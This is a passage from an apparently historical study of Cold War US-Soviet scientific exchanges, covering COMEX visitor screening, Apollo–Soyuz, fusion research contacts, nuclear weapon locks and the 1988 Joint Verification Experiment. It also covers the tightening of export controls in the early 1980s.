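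On a simple count, the United States had lost five of the twelve exchanges and won four, but the committee concluded that together they had brought it a "moderate net advantage". The committee evidently gave some subjects much more weight than others. It thought the most significant intelligence had come from radio and electronics, where meetings with Soviet engineers showed that American analysts had underestimated them. Such contacts also produced the first sign that Soviet satellites would transmit on frequencies between 20 and 40 megacycles. The losses to Poland counted for less because they arose mainly from the low priority of intelligence on Polish housing, steel and coal.

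The committee could list what Americans had brought home, such as vaccine samples and equipment, but it mostly had to guess what the Soviet visitors had learned. It knew of no case in which they had seen a classified project, though it had some evidence of smaller gains. One delegate had pocketed part of an electronic tube, and an American physicist said another visitor could absorb as much as "any ten US scientists". Because the committee knew more about American gains than Soviet ones, it could easily have overestimated how well the United States was doing by comparison. By 1962 it thought the Soviet Union might be slightly ahead outside atomic energy. That could reflect the growth of scientific visits after the 1958 agreement or a more cautious view of what visitors took home.

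The taconite visit also shows how little effect a negative opinion from the committee could have. The committee predicted a net loss during planning, but the visit went ahead in 1957. The Soviet delegates already knew the American literature on taconite but still seemed to value what they saw. Afterwards the committee judged that the loss had been slight, partly because the visitors had revealed something about Soviet iron reserves.

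### Tools short of a ban

Officials usually tried to change a worrying visit before they tried to stop it. According to Deutch and colleagues of the Corson panel, the government most often suggested a different programme or itinerary and the exchange proceeded. It had several tools:

- Refusal kept a particular person out, at the risk of retaliation. For the 1964–65 academic year, the State Department rejected 16 of the 46 graduate students and young scholars whom the Soviet ministry nominated. Besides the six nuclear researchers, five wanted to study computers and automatic control and five worked in other sensitive areas of electronics. The ministry rejected twelve Americans that year.
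- Delay pending reciprocity left room for a bargain. In August 1961 the department offered to accept Soviet high-energy physicists if the ministry would guarantee places for a similar number of Americans. The ministry never replied, and the delay became a lasting refusal.
- A shorter itinerary kept a visitor away from a particular factory or laboratory. It worked best against tours and did little to limit what someone could learn in a year at one bench.
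- A narrower topic, or a different host department, could reduce the know-how a long-term visitor picked up. The host had to enforce the limit, and the subject could come back under another name, as fracture mechanics apparently did under the heading of corrosion.
- Travel limits made movements easier to follow. In 1958 a Soviet participant could go anywhere within 25 miles of his university, but had to give four working days' written notice of a longer trip, with his route, means of transport and overnight stops. The department abolished closed areas for exchange participants in July 1962 and afterwards barred them only from installations and conferences that the Defense Department called sensitive.
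- Export rules could apply even if no equipment moved, because showing technical data to a foreign visitor might legally count as an export. COMEX told the licensing offices when a visitor's programme might need their review.
- Host reporting could reveal a visitor who strayed from his agreed subject or itinerary, provided that the host noticed and was willing to tell the government.

Refusals are a poor measure of how well screening worked, because Soviet officials could plan for them. Byrnes and some of his colleagues suspected that the ministry had put forward the 16 expecting rejection but hoping that one or two would get through. It may also have wanted an excuse to reject Americans.

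Deutch and colleagues say that up to 1982 the government had not denied any visas over projected technology loss. This seems to conflict with Byrnes, who describes visa denials in computing, high-speed gas dynamics and microelectronics. Deutch and colleagues were discussing privately sponsored exchanges, so their statement may apply only to those. Officials may also have distinguished between turning down a nomination and formally denying a visa.

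### Five requests about computers

In 1962 the State Department received a series of Soviet requests, each of which looked routine on its own. The first came in January, when A. A. Dorodnitsyn, director of the Soviet Academy's computing centre, pressed New York University hard to take two Soviet scientists. McGrath listed the requests and the answers in the CIA's journal soon afterwards.

| Soviet request | American answer |
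|---|---|
| Two scientists to spend two months at New York University's computing centre | Held up pending a review of reciprocity, and still not approved when McGrath wrote |
| A student to attend the Western Joint Computer Conference in Los Angeles | Refused |
| A. V. Petrosian, a "scientific worker" from Yerevan, to study computer technology for an extended period at the University of Illinois | No action pending a review of reciprocity |
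| An education delegation to add an IBM site at Rochester to its tour | Refused, with a warning to send such requests to the State Department |
| M. M. Golansky, an economist, to tour places that used computers in economic planning | Cut to a brief tour of eastern university computing centres doing unclassified research |

The requests came through different channels. Dorodnitsyn approached the New York centre, someone wrote directly to a professor at Illinois, and a Soviet embassy official went to IBM without telling the State Department. Golansky was coming as a guest of the American Council of Learned Societies. The Illinois professor had no way of knowing what the embassy had asked IBM, but officials in Washington could compare all five requests, and they concluded that they were part of one concerted effort to learn about American computing and automation.

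U.S. officials had good reason to suspect that the separate Soviet requests were connected. Soviet negotiators had refused to include in the 1962–63 agreement an exchange of automation specialists that would have let Americans see Soviet work in return. The separate requests would have given the Soviets much of the same access without giving Americans any. The department still answered each request individually, so it never had to prove the connection to the Soviet side.

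McGrath offers no evidence from Moscow that anyone coordinated the five Soviet institutions' requests to see American computers. By 1962 mathematicians, teachers and economic planners all had their own reasons to want to see them, and the requests could have come within a few months of each other by chance. Golansky was the most worrying of the five proposed visitors because he was very competent and had a record of involvement with Soviet intelligence. He was also the only one McGrath reports that the department let in, on a reduced tour.

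If there was a plan, the answers closed four of its routes and narrowed the fifth. They were sensible even if there was no plan, because the Soviet side still had to offer something in return for access to a field it had kept out of the agreement. Byrnes reports that the department also turned down a Soviet computer scholar in 1962 because Moscow would not exchange delegations in that field, although he may be describing one of McGrath's cases.

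McGrath chose the story to answer Wylie's complaint that the exchanges were one-sided, and he conceded that one case did not prove the system always worked. He also could not say what the Soviet Union learned about the same machines from publications or visits to other countries.

### How the committee became COMEX

The intelligence agencies set up their committee on exchanges on 28 February 1956 to get as much intelligence as possible from the visits. William Bundy was the first chairman and Guy Coriden ran the secretariat, both from the CIA. In spring 1959 the United States Intelligence Board, which brought together the heads of the intelligence agencies, took over the committee, and directive DCID 2/6 became its charter. The Commerce Department joined that July because it controlled exports of technical data.

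President Kennedy thought the board had too many committees, so in 1963 the board replaced this one with an Interagency Intelligence Advisory Group on Exchanges, which had the same members and duties. By then the number of visitors was a strain. The State Department had been circulating a long report on the status of each exchange, but stopped in about 1964 or 1965 because there were too many to list.

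The bilateral agreements of the 1970s nearly overwhelmed the screening system. Officials had a procedure for visits under the general exchange agreement, but nobody had worked out how to apply it to the new joint projects. Parts of the old review still worked. For example, the Commerce Department had a form for comments on proposed exchanges, and there was a weekly list of Soviet commercial travellers.

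In March 1974, almost two years after the first of these agreements, the United States Intelligence Board asked an ad hoc group to study the problem. The board's *Interim Report of the Ad Hoc Intelligence Group on Exchanges* (1974) found that contacts had grown remarkably, but the agencies had not hired more people to deal with them, and some had cut their staff. It warned that the intelligence agencies' contribution would get worse even if staffing stayed level. The group was asking for more staff, so it had reason to exaggerate. But the State Department added to the difficulty that same year by breaking up its exchanges staff and dividing the work among its country desks.

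Defense Department members of the group also wanted a major study of how much technology the Soviet Union had gained from the expanded contacts. The group could not agree on how to conduct the study alongside other government studies and postponed it for further discussion. As a result, the people judging visits still knew little about how their earlier judgements had turned out.

The group recommended that it become a permanent Committee on Exchanges, and the committee used the name COMEX in its last years. It covered official exchanges, the bilateral agreements and commercial visits, and its remit included visitors from the Soviet Union, Eastern Europe and China.

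By 1981 the Senate's intelligence committee was asking what the agencies were doing about the loss of technology. William Casey, the director of central intelligence, replied with the Summary Report, which acknowledged that the agencies had treated the problem as "a secondary priority, at best". He also announced a new committee to deal with every way technology could leave the country. McMahon (1981), then in charge of the CIA's analysts, had proposed the committee in *Technology Transfer Organizations*, which he sent to Casey in September.

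The new body, the Technology Transfer Intelligence Committee, began work in December 1981. COMEX continued as one of its subcommittees, and another dealt with export licences and illegal trade. Officials drafted an order to rescind DCID 2/6, COMEX's separate charter. According to the Intelligence Community Staff's *Technology Transfer Intelligence Committee (TTIC)* (1982), COMEX's staff became the new committee's staff, which included people from the CIA, the FBI and the Customs Service, and the Defense Department was due to send someone soon. The staff were also working a good deal of overtime to enter COMEX's records into a computer.

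There was a practical case for the merger, since a Soviet ministry that wanted a process might send an engineer to see it, try to buy the equipment, or do both, and officials who reviewed only the visit could miss the purchase. The merger also changed the reviewers' purpose. The 1956 committee was meant to maximise what Americans learned from exchanges, whereas the staff of 1982 described their job as helping other agencies prevent the unwanted transfer of technology. Under an early version of the new charter, the committee would still have proposed exchanges and arranged briefings for American travellers. The shorter directive drafted that autumn omitted both tasks, although its drafters said they were leaving out procedural detail.

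### The rates reported in 1982

The Corson panel's intelligence subpanel published the only overall figures on how COMEX handled proposals. The committee looked at every programme sent to it but formally reviewed only about 7 percent, because it expected the rest to pose no significant problem. It judged that about a third of the reviewed programmes posed significant technology transfer problems and that perhaps half raised "some" concerns.

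Out of every 1,000 programmes, COMEX would have passed 930 after a first look and formally reviewed 70. It would have found a significant problem in about 23 of the 70 (a third) and some concern in about 35 (half). The subpanel does not make clear whether the 35 include the 23. If they do not, COMEX had concerns about nearly 6 percent of all programmes.

These rates look far too low compared with those in Carlucci's letter, which the CIA circulated in January 1982. He wrote that each year reviewers recommended refusal or significant changes for at least half the Soviet nominees in the exchange of graduate students and young teachers. He also said that 11 of the 25 scientists the Soviet Academy nominated in 1980 proposed topics that posed a significant risk of losing critical technology, and that the other 14 also caused some concern.

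Both sets of figures could be right, because Carlucci was describing two small programmes, mostly for long research stays. If the student exchange still brought about 50 Soviet researchers a year, half of them plus the 11 academy scientists would come to about 36 people. That would be 2.3 percent of COMEX's caseload if it screened roughly 1,500 programmes a year. This total is plausible because several thousand Soviet citizens came annually under some kind of exchange, many of them in delegations, and COMEX also handled other countries. On this reading, officials rarely objected to most visitors but often objected to scientists who came to work in laboratories.

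The rates at which COMEX objected suggest that it was not trying to shut the exchanges down, but they do not show how often its judgements were right. Nobody reported checking a sample of the 930 programmes in every 1,000 that got only a first look. If one in 50 of those had leaked something important, that would have been about 19 programmes, almost as many as the 23 that COMEX identified as significant problems. Some of those 23 might also have been harmless.

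The initial review also depended on what the Soviet side put in writing. In Rozhdestvensky's case, officials learned the subject of his research paper only after he had left. If reviewers rarely raised concerns, that could mean Soviet officials had learned to avoid the words that worried them, though Carlucci's account of recent nominations suggests otherwise.

To measure how well the screening worked, officials would have needed to track how Soviet laboratories and factories used what visitors had learned. The CIA told the Senate in 1981 that it had only recently begun to concentrate on the military value of lost technology, whatever the channel. The subpanel's view that universities were a very small part of the problem therefore rested on a lack of detected losses as well as on confidence in the screening.

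### Visits that escaped control

Screening depended heavily on hosts, and many of them did not want to do it. In 1957 the FBI persuaded the State Department to ask universities to meet the first few East European scholars at the airport, record where they lived and report their travel plans. The universities refused on principle to take any part in surveillance, believing that a university that informed on its guests would lose its independence. Some scientists also thought the rules petty. Byrnes describes an eminent scientist who protested when the State Department kept a Soviet guest out of sensitive industrial plants, although the guest had already made thirteen trips between September and March and had planned another lasting 69 days.

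The federal government had more influence over visits it paid for. It received the research programmes for these visits well before the visitors arrived, and could ask for changes or withhold approval. Deutch and colleagues found that limits on privately funded visitors depended even more on the host's cooperation. Hosts' reports on their visitors, like American travellers' trip reports, were often late or missing. Hosts could also reject the conditions openly, as Stanford did over a Soviet robotics specialist in the early 1980s.

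Private invitations were a related weakness, and they were increasing by 1982. The 1962 requests to Illinois and IBM had gone directly to the hosts, and the State Department could stop them only because it found out in time. American companies' own agreements with the GKNT left another gap. Companies did not have to notify the Commerce Department of these agreements until the Export Administration Act of 1979. Officials could learn from a notice that a relationship existed, but not what an engineer might explain to a visitor.

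East European visitors were easier to overlook than Soviet ones. COMEX reviewed their programmes, but once in the country they faced none of the travel restrictions that applied to Soviet visitors. Soviet ministries could still benefit from what the East Europeans learned, as Carlucci alleged in the case of Gyorgy Zimmer, the Hungarian bubble-memory physicist.

Communist governments could also avoid visitor screening by using companies they owned in the United States. The CIA counted at least 30 such companies: 17 Polish, five Soviet, five Czechoslovak and three Hungarian. Because they were American companies under state law, they could buy and study controlled equipment without breaking export rules, as long as they did not try to send the equipment or its technical data abroad.

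The screening system had developed around visitors from communist countries and largely did not cover others. Deutch and colleagues reported that Soviet intelligence officers often questioned students from the Third World and might recruit them. A student from a non-aligned country could work in an American laboratory without COMEX seeing his name. American visa screening also did not apply when Soviet scientists met Western colleagues abroad, for instance at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis near Vienna, which 17 countries from both blocs funded. The CIA believed that Soviet staff there steered the choice of research projects and used the institute's computer links to search Western scientific databases.

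## Joint projects designed to limit what was shared

COMEX could keep a Soviet engineer out of a sensitive laboratory, but some joint projects required each side to show the other working technology. Two spacecraft, for example, can dock only if their builders agree on the parts that touch. For such projects, the two governments tried to agree on an interface, meaning the few dimensions, signals or measurements that both sides needed, and to keep the rest of the technology to themselves.

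### Apollo–Soyuz

On 24 May 1972 President Nixon and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, agreed to dock an American Apollo with a Soviet Soyuz in orbit in July 1975. According to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission, NASA wanted flight experience in the years before the Space Shuttle was ready. The Soviet government had lost the race to the Moon and wanted to show that its technology was as good as America's.

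Earlier docking gear had a probe on one craft and a socket on the other. The joint team instead designed two matching rings, either of which could actively capture the other. Jenks (2021) describes the docking system as a technological fix meant to bridge the ideological divide, and with it neither government had to fly the passive half. Each country built its own ring. Its engineers needed to know the size of the other ring, where its latches sat and how hard the two craft would meet, but not the design of the other side's engines, heat shield or guidance computer.

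The air inside the two craft was a harder problem. Apollo's crew breathed pure oxygen at about a third of normal atmospheric pressure, while Soyuz carried ordinary air at full pressure, so astronauts could not move directly between them. NASA built a docking module to serve as an airlock, and Soviet engineers lowered the pressure in Soyuz to shorten the transfers. NASA's *Apollo Soyuz, mission evaluation report* says that the two spacecraft needed only minor changes from earlier flights and that the module was the only new part. If the engineers had redesigned one cabin to match the other, they would have had to explain much more about how each worked.

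Joint working groups settled the details slowly. *The Partnership*, NASA's official history of the project, quotes July 1972 notes in which one American chairman complained that he could not trust the translations and that everyone spent a lot of time on trivia. Another engineer found diagrams and pictures more useful than words.

Soviet officials had to disclose more than the docking system required, because American astronauts were going to board a Soyuz and NASA wanted to understand its safety record. Three cosmonauts had died in June 1971 when a valve opened and their cabin lost its air, and Soviet officials eventually told NASA what had happened. In August 1974 Soyuz 15 failed to dock with the space station Salyut 3. Tom Stafford, the American commander, told reporters the next month that General Vladimir Shatalov had given him the full story. According to NASA's account, Shatalov then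 explained that the flight had tested automatic docking for future unmanned supply craft. Soviet supply craft did later dock that way, but Shatalov left out that Salyut 3 was a military reconnaissance station and that the crew had been meant to board it.

The Soviet side was also slow to open its sites. Americans trained at the cosmonauts' centre outside Moscow, but the three astronauts did not see the Baikonur launch site until April 1975, less than three months before the flight. The cosmonauts had visited the Kennedy Space Center in Florida that February. Soviet hosts also seem to have eavesdropped during the visits, since Astronomy's *50 years since the ‘Handshake in Space’* mentions wiretaps.

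Critics in the United States called the Apollo–Soyuz flight a giveaway of American technology, although Senator William Proxmire, one of the best known, worried more about whether Soyuz was safe. The charge is weak for hardware, because this was Apollo's last flight and the new American part was an airlock. It is more plausible for know-how. Soviet engineers spent three years watching how NASA reviewed designs, traced faults and ran a control room, and an agreement about a docking ring could not stop them from learning from that. Nobody has published evidence that what they learned improved a Soviet missile or spacecraft, but such an improvement would be very hard to trace.

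The clearest transfer was the docking system, which both sides had meant to share. NASA writes in the preface to its history that planners expected later flights and rescue missions to use the same hardware concepts. Soviet engineers kept developing the docking ring, and in 1995 the Space Shuttle docked with the Russian station Mir using a Russian-built descendant of it.

### The tokamak in Moscow

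In fusion research, the most valuable knowledge flowed from the Soviet Union to the West. The Soviet, British and American governments had declassified most of their work on magnetic fusion by 1958. At a conference in Novosibirsk in 1968, Lev Artsimovich of Moscow's Kurchatov Institute reported that electrons in the T-3 tokamak had reached about 10 million degrees. A tokamak is a doughnut-shaped chamber in which magnetic fields hold a hot gas away from the walls. Many American physicists did not believe him, because the Soviet team had measured the temperature indirectly and a small number of unusually fast electrons could have skewed the result.

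Artsimovich invited a team from Britain's Culham laboratory to measure the temperature of the gas themselves. In 1969 the British physicists shipped several tonnes of equipment to Moscow and fired a ruby laser into the gas. Moving electrons shift the wavelength of the light they scatter, so the hotter the gas, the wider the spread of wavelengths. The measurements confirmed the Soviet claim. Princeton converted its main fusion machine, which used a rival design, into a tokamak and had it running the following year. Other American laboratories built their own.

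The visitors needed a window into the chamber and time on the machine, but nothing secret, and Soviet physicists had already published the principle of the design. The main risk to the Soviet side was that foreigners would work at an institute with a long history in the Soviet bomb programme. In return, the Soviets gained credibility they could not have earned alone, and their physicists could watch experts use a laser technique that the British had mastered first. No secrets are known to have leaked in either direction, but this case is easier than most because both sides wanted the result published.

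### Rudakov's lectures

Inertial fusion, another approach to fusion, was much closer to weapons. A laser or particle beam compresses a tiny fuel pellet until it ignites, and a hydrogen bomb also compresses its fuel. The United States had therefore kept its laser fusion work secret from the start. Science for the People, a magazine critical of military research, dates the secret programme at the Livermore laboratory in California to 1963. It says Soviet and French laser research was more advanced by 1968, and that Washington had declassified some of the research by 1971 to spur American work.

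In 1976 Leonid Rudakov, also of the Kurchatov Institute, lectured in the United States about a fuel pellet he had designed. His electron beam produced X-rays that crushed the fuel, rather than hitting the fuel directly. The US government kept this principle, called radiation implosion, classified because American hydrogen bombs used it. After Rudakov left, callers from Washington urged officials at each laboratory he had visited to keep the talk quiet and not to comment on its importance.

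The calls failed, and the magazines *Laser Focus* and *Science* reported the affair that autumn. *Science* repeated a joke that the work was "classified at Sandia but declassified in Russia". Researchers at Sandia, an American weapons laboratory, were working on the same problem. Physics Today's *Sandia and Kurchatov groups claim electron‐beam fusion* (1977) reported that Sandia researchers believed they had produced about a million neutrons per pulse from fusion, and that Rudakov's group had reported similar amounts the year before. Rudakov's American hosts could learn from everything he said but could not lawfully discuss the most interesting part with him.

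How far the idea spread from these lectures is disputed. In 1979 the US government was trying to stop *The Progressive* from printing Howard Morland's article on how the hydrogen bomb works. Ray Kidder, a weapons physicist at Livermore who thought there was little secret left to protect, wrote to Hans Bethe, the Nobel laureate whose affidavit supported the government. Morland published their letters in *The 1979 Bethe–Kidder Correspondence* (2002). Kidder cited a 1977 report from Osaka University that referred to Rudakov's paper and, in his view, showed that Japanese scientists fully understood radiation implosion. He also cited a classified letter about a laboratory near Munich, where a German physicist had explained the method to him in detail and added that he knew it was classified.

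Bethe was not persuaded. He thought only the *Laser Focus* article was really important, and it did not mention bombs. *Science* did mention them, but not the X-rays. A foreign weapons designer would have had to put the two together, and Bethe joked that the most creative scientists read very little. He pointed out that the Osaka report dealt with shock waves driven by radiation, which physicists at Los Alamos had known about during the Second World War without seeing how to build a hydrogen bomb from them. He also noted that able French physicists had taken ten years to get from their first atomic bomb to a thermonuclear test. (It was nearer eight and a half, since the first French test was in 1960 rather than 1958.)

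Kidder was trying to undermine an affidavit that Bethe was defending. The German evidence is weaker than Kidder made it sound. The classified letter does not mention Rudakov, and it says Livermore had heard similar stories "over the past few years", so the Germans may have worked out the idea independently. The Osaka citation is better evidence that Rudakov's version spread. Bethe most feared South Africa and Argentina, which had no strong laser fusion programme and, as far as he knew, no atomic bomb to build on. A Japanese or German physicist could understand the principle without making South Africa or Argentina any more dangerous.

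Readers of *Science* also learned from Washington's reaction that the American government considered the subject sensitive and that it was related to the hydrogen bomb. Before the calls, a listener at one of Rudakov's lectures could have taken his pellet for one clever design among many. The secrecy rules remained in place for many years after the secret became public. The Department of Energy decided to declassify portions of Livermore's work only in December 1993, according to Physics Today's *Veil of Secrecy is Lifted from Parts of Livermore’s Laser Fusion Program* (1994).

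### Locks on nuclear weapons

In the early 1960s, American officials decided to tell the Soviet Union about permissive action links, which they had only just begun installing. A permissive action link is a coded lock inside a nuclear weapon that keeps part of the arming circuit open until someone enters the right code, so a rogue officer or a thief cannot set the weapon off. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered these locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe. That December John McNaughton, the Defense Department's general counsel, described the idea in a public speech at the University of Michigan. The administration wanted the Soviet Union to protect its weapons too, since an unauthorised Soviet launch could start a war neither government wanted.

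A Soviet reader of the speech could learn that the locks existed, what they were for and that the United States thought them worth having. American officials withheld the circuits, the codes and the methods of preventing a bypass. A good lock is built deep into the firing system, so a full drawing of one would also have revealed much about the warhead. The law on nuclear weapons data already prohibited such disclosures. Neither side had anyone to supervise, because nobody had to visit a laboratory or handle a device.

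No published evidence suggests that this disclosure helped the Soviet Union build or defeat a weapon, but whether it did any good is less clear. The Soviet Union later put locks on its own weapons, though its leaders distrusted their officers enough to want locks even without the disclosure.

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, compares this case with later American dealings with Russia, China and Pakistan in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024). He asks why states sometimes help rivals make their nuclear weapons safer and sometimes refuse, even when they would benefit from helping. Part of his answer is the complexity of the technology. A government can pass on the idea of a simple lock in a speech. More complex safety systems depend on know-how, so engineers from both countries have to work together and risk revealing how their weapons are built. Ding argues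 that this cooperation is more likely to succeed if they have built up trust through earlier technical contacts.

His comparison helps explain why the 1962 disclosure was so easy, but four cases are too few to separate the effect of trust between scientists from that of the politics around them. American and Russian weapons scientists worked together extensively in the 1990s, after years of contact, but also after the Soviet Union had collapsed and Moscow needed the money. Contacts between American and Chinese weapons laboratories ended in the late 1990s amid accusations of espionage, which damaged both trust and political support.

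RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security Without Diffusing Technology?* (2025) cites the locks as a precedent for AI and calls the exchange "cooperation", which overstates it if the Soviet side mostly listened.

### The Joint Verification Experiment

The most elaborate attempt to limit what a joint project revealed came in 1988, when American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 had limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, but the US Senate had not approved it, partly because the two governments disagreed about how to check the size of a test.

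Soviet officials preferred seismology, which estimates a bomb's yield from ground tremors measured thousands of kilometres away. The Reagan administration considered seismology too inaccurate and wanted to use CORRTEX, an American system that measures the shock wave within metres of the bomb. Lamb (1988) compared the uncertainties of the two methods in *Monitoring Yields of Underground Nuclear Tests Using Hydrodynamic Methods*. The last column of the table applies each uncertainty to a test of exactly 150 kilotons.

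| Method | Uncertainty at 95% confidence | Likely range of estimates (kilotons) |
|---|---|---|
| Seismic estimates then in use, according to the State Department | Factor of 2 | 75–300 |
| Best seismic methods, without calibrating the Soviet site | Factor of 1.5–1.6 | About 94–240 at worst |
| Best seismic methods, after calibration | Factor of 1.3 | About 115–195 |
| CORRTEX at the Soviet site, according to the State Department | Factor of 1.3 | About 115–195 |
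| CORRTEX in Nevada, according to the State Department | Within about 15% | About 130–173 |

On these figures, CORRTEX had little or no advantage over seismology once scientists had calibrated the Soviet site. The State Department was promoting CORRTEX, but Lamb, a physicist at the University of Illinois, noted that nobody had yet comprehensively reviewed its accuracy.

CORRTEX used a cable in a hole beside the bomb. As the shock wave spread, it crushed the cable, and electrical pulses sent down from the surface showed how much was left. Lamb gives a simplified model of how the shock wave's speed reveals the yield:

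D = A + Bu, where u is proportional to √(W / ρR³)

D is the speed of the shock front, u the speed of the rock just behind it, W the yield, R the distance the front has travelled and ρ the density of the rock. A and B are constants that depend on the kind of rock. For granite, they are about 2.8 kilometres per second and 1.45. Scientists who know the rock's properties and measure R over time can work out D, and from that the yield. The calculation includes only one fact about the bomb, its yield, which the treaty limited.

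In practice the method revealed more than that. Preparing a test took eight to ten weeks, so foreign inspectors would have time to watch the work. They also had to examine the outside of the bomb's canister, which could be up to 15 metres long, because a large or oddly shaped one would distort the shock wave. The cable could also pick up the bomb's electromagnetic pulse, a burst of radio energy that an expert might use to learn about the bomb's design and performance. American engineers had designed CORRTEX's recorders not to capture that pulse, and Lamb wrote that the United States could insist on the same for Soviet equipment in Nevada. The experiment's files at the National Archives list an evaluation of an "anti-intrusion device" and a memo on intrusiveness.

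The agreement for the experiment ran to 105 pages. The Los Angeles Times article *Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat* describes how the two sides enforced it in Nevada. Some 45 Soviet specialists lived in the desert settlement of Mercury and had to stay there during the six other American tests held while they were in the country. Americans could not enter the orange fence around the Soviet trailers without an invitation. Another fence protected the cables connecting Soviet instruments to the bomb, with signs warning that deadly force was authorised. Either side could search the other's personal belongings.

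Both governments also disclosed secrets so that the measurements could be interpreted. On 28 June 1988 they exchanged yields, seismic records and geological data for five past tests each, and swapped rock cores from their test sites. Troy Wade, a senior official at the Department of Energy, said the Americans had never seen Soviet yields before.

The governments kept the designs of their bombs secret, which made the experiment less informative. Soviet negotiators had first suggested that each side supply the bomb for the explosion at the other's site. The visitors could then have compared their readings with a yield calculated from their own design. Instead, each country exploded its own bomb, so the visitors had no independent figure to check their readings against. The two sides agreed to treat one of the measurements, from a cable in the same hole as the bomb, as the true yield.

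The explosion in Nevada on 17 August was expected to yield about 140 kilotons, and according to press reports, American seismic data agreed. But the two American cable readings were slightly above 150 and slightly above 160 kilotons. Lamb calculated that if the yield was 140 and CORRTEX was as accurate as the State Department claimed, the chance of two such readings was about one in 300. This figure seems to treat the readings as independent, although both cables ran through the same ground, so the real chance was probably higher. Even so, the Department of Energy reportedly decided to check the yield by analysing the radioactive debris. When the Soviet explosion took place on 14 September, the White House announced that the experiments had shown CORRTEX to be effective and "nonintrusive" (Reagan Library, 1988).

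Americans committed the only known breach. On 17 July, Soviet inspectors at the Semipalatinsk test site opened a crate of personal belongings and found tools, wire, soil and rock that the agreement did not allow to leave. Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Protest U.S. Removal of A-Test Items* says the crate belonged to a US official and two contractors, and that Moscow demanded their expulsion. Officials who described the material called it militarily sensitive because the rock could help in estimating Soviet yields. A day later, according to Los Angeles Times' *3 Americans Who Took ‘Souvenirs’ Barred from Soviet Site*, spokesmen described the items as a small hammer, a piece of barbed wire and some rock samples, and denied any spying. The inspection worked whether or not the three were spying, and the denial is plausible because the Soviet side had already officially handed over core samples from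 the site.

In 1990 the United States and the Soviet Union ratified the treaty with new rules for checking it. Participants later said they had also gained contacts with the other side, which the 105 pages did not cover. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* quotes Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team in Nevada, as saying that the main result was the chance to talk with American nuclear physicists. These contacts began the cooperation between weapons laboratories that Ding considers so important for later nuclear safety projects. They also let each side learn who worked in the other's weapons laboratories and in what roles, which intelligence officers would have wanted to know.

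### When the interface held

A narrow interface protected secrets best when engineers could write down everything the other side needed and each country could build and operate its own part. A docking ring and a crushed cable both met these conditions. It also helped if visitors could not reach the sensitive equipment or their instruments could not record it, because the hosts then did not have to trust the visitors.

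Limiting exchanges to technical interfaces could not protect an idea that was easy to explain. Rudakov was able to describe radiation implosion in a lecture. Soviet officials had evidently cleared him to discuss it, and American rules could only stop Americans from doing so. Limiting exchanges to interfaces also gave less protection when people worked together for years, as on Apollo–Soyuz, or when one side's safety depended on understanding the other's failures.

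In all five cases, the evidence that little leaked comes mostly from participants and from the absence of published complaints. The Joint Verification Experiment had the tightest controls and is the best documented, but it took months of work at each site, and the Nevada test alone cost $25 million. Neither government could have afforded such precautions for every visiting scientist. According to the National Research Council, the bilateral agreement on atomic energy alone led to hundreds of exchanges. In most of them, hosts had to judge what to show their guests.

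## The tightening of controls in 1980–85 and its costs

The United States first cut its scientific contacts with the Soviet Union in 1980, to punish the Soviet government for invading Afghanistan in December 1979 and for arresting Andrei Sakharov on 22 January 1980 and exiling him to the city of Gorky. Sakharov was a physicist who had helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb and later became the country's best-known human rights campaigner.

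Nine days later, Frank Press, President Carter's science adviser, described the American response at a hearing transcribed in the U.S. House of Representatives' *The Helsinki Forum and East-West Scientific Exchange* (1980). The government had indefinitely postponed three high-level meetings on health, housing and agriculture. It had also held back American equipment for a joint project on magnetohydrodynamics, a way of generating electricity by passing hot, electrically charged gas through a magnetic field. It left the bilateral agreements in place but was reviewing every activity planned under them. It would allow only low-level exchanges of specific scientific interest to the United States or with a humanitarian purpose such as health.

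According to Press, the exchanges had been improving, and the Soviet side had begun to send younger and abler scientists, including Jewish scholars. He credited Soviet research with wastewater methods that would have cost the United States $55 million to develop, and with fusion data that had saved about $10 million and up to two years of experiments. He did not show the calculations behind these figures, and the agencies that ran the programmes had reason to give high estimates. Press acknowledged that Washington had already dropped some joint work on energy and on moving ships through ice because the Soviet side had not provided the information or access it had promised.

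Many American scientists also wanted to protest. The Federation of American Scientists proposed that scientists personally pledge to avoid official exchanges until Sakharov returned from exile. Wallerstein, a staff consultant to the Corson panel, wrote in *The Historical Context of National Security Concerns About Science and Technology* (1982) that the academies' exchanges were curtailed. The Heritage Foundation says that the National Academy of Sciences cancelled its federally funded exchange in 1980, but the academy cannot have cancelled all of it, because it was still arranging Soviet visits in late 1981.

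President Reagan made further cuts after the Polish government imposed martial law in December 1981, letting the agreements on science and technology, energy and space lapse. *U.S. Effort to Protect Research May Kill It Off, Scientists Fear* (Ackland and Atlas, 1982) reported that one of the refusals to renew threatened an experiment at Fermilab, a physics laboratory near Chicago, for which the Soviet Union had planned to ship about $1 million of its own equipment.

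### How export controls came to cover talk

While these sanctions reduced official visits, a separate change in export policy gave officials a way to control conferences and laboratory conversations. In 1976 a Pentagon task force under Fred Bucy, the president of Texas Instruments, had argued that export controls should concentrate on design and manufacturing know-how instead of finished products. Congress took up the idea in the Export Administration Act of 1979, which required the Defense Department to list "militarily critical" technologies. The resulting list, about 700 pages long, was secret, so many researchers could not check whether it included their work.

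Two sets of regulations already covered technical information. The State Department's arms rules applied to anything connected with weapons, and the Commerce Department's rules applied to civilian technology that also had military uses. Under either, an engineer might need a licence to describe a controlled process to a Hungarian visitor in a California lecture hall, just as he would to post the drawings to Budapest.

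Reagan's officials argued publicly for using such powers. In a January 1982 letter to *Science*, Frank Carlucci wrote that the exchanges had mostly not been reciprocal and that Moscow exploited them in a "highly orchestrated, centrally directed effort". In March, Lawrence Brady, an assistant secretary of commerce, told former intelligence officers that the KGB's network worked "like a gigantic vacuum cleaner". According to *Physics Today*, he had already urged Congress to tighten export controls while in a more junior post at the department. William Carey, the executive officer of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, disagreed, arguing that the open communication the Pentagon complained about had helped to make American technology superior.

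In January 1982, Admiral Bobby Inman, the CIA's deputy director, suggested that scientists voluntarily submit more of their papers for government review before publication. Cryptographers had recently agreed to try this with the National Security Agency. The Corson panel later doubted that other fields could do the same. It pointed out in the National Academies' *Improving the Current System* that cryptography was a small field whose researchers understood the military importance of their work, and that the agency had unusually good experts to judge their papers.

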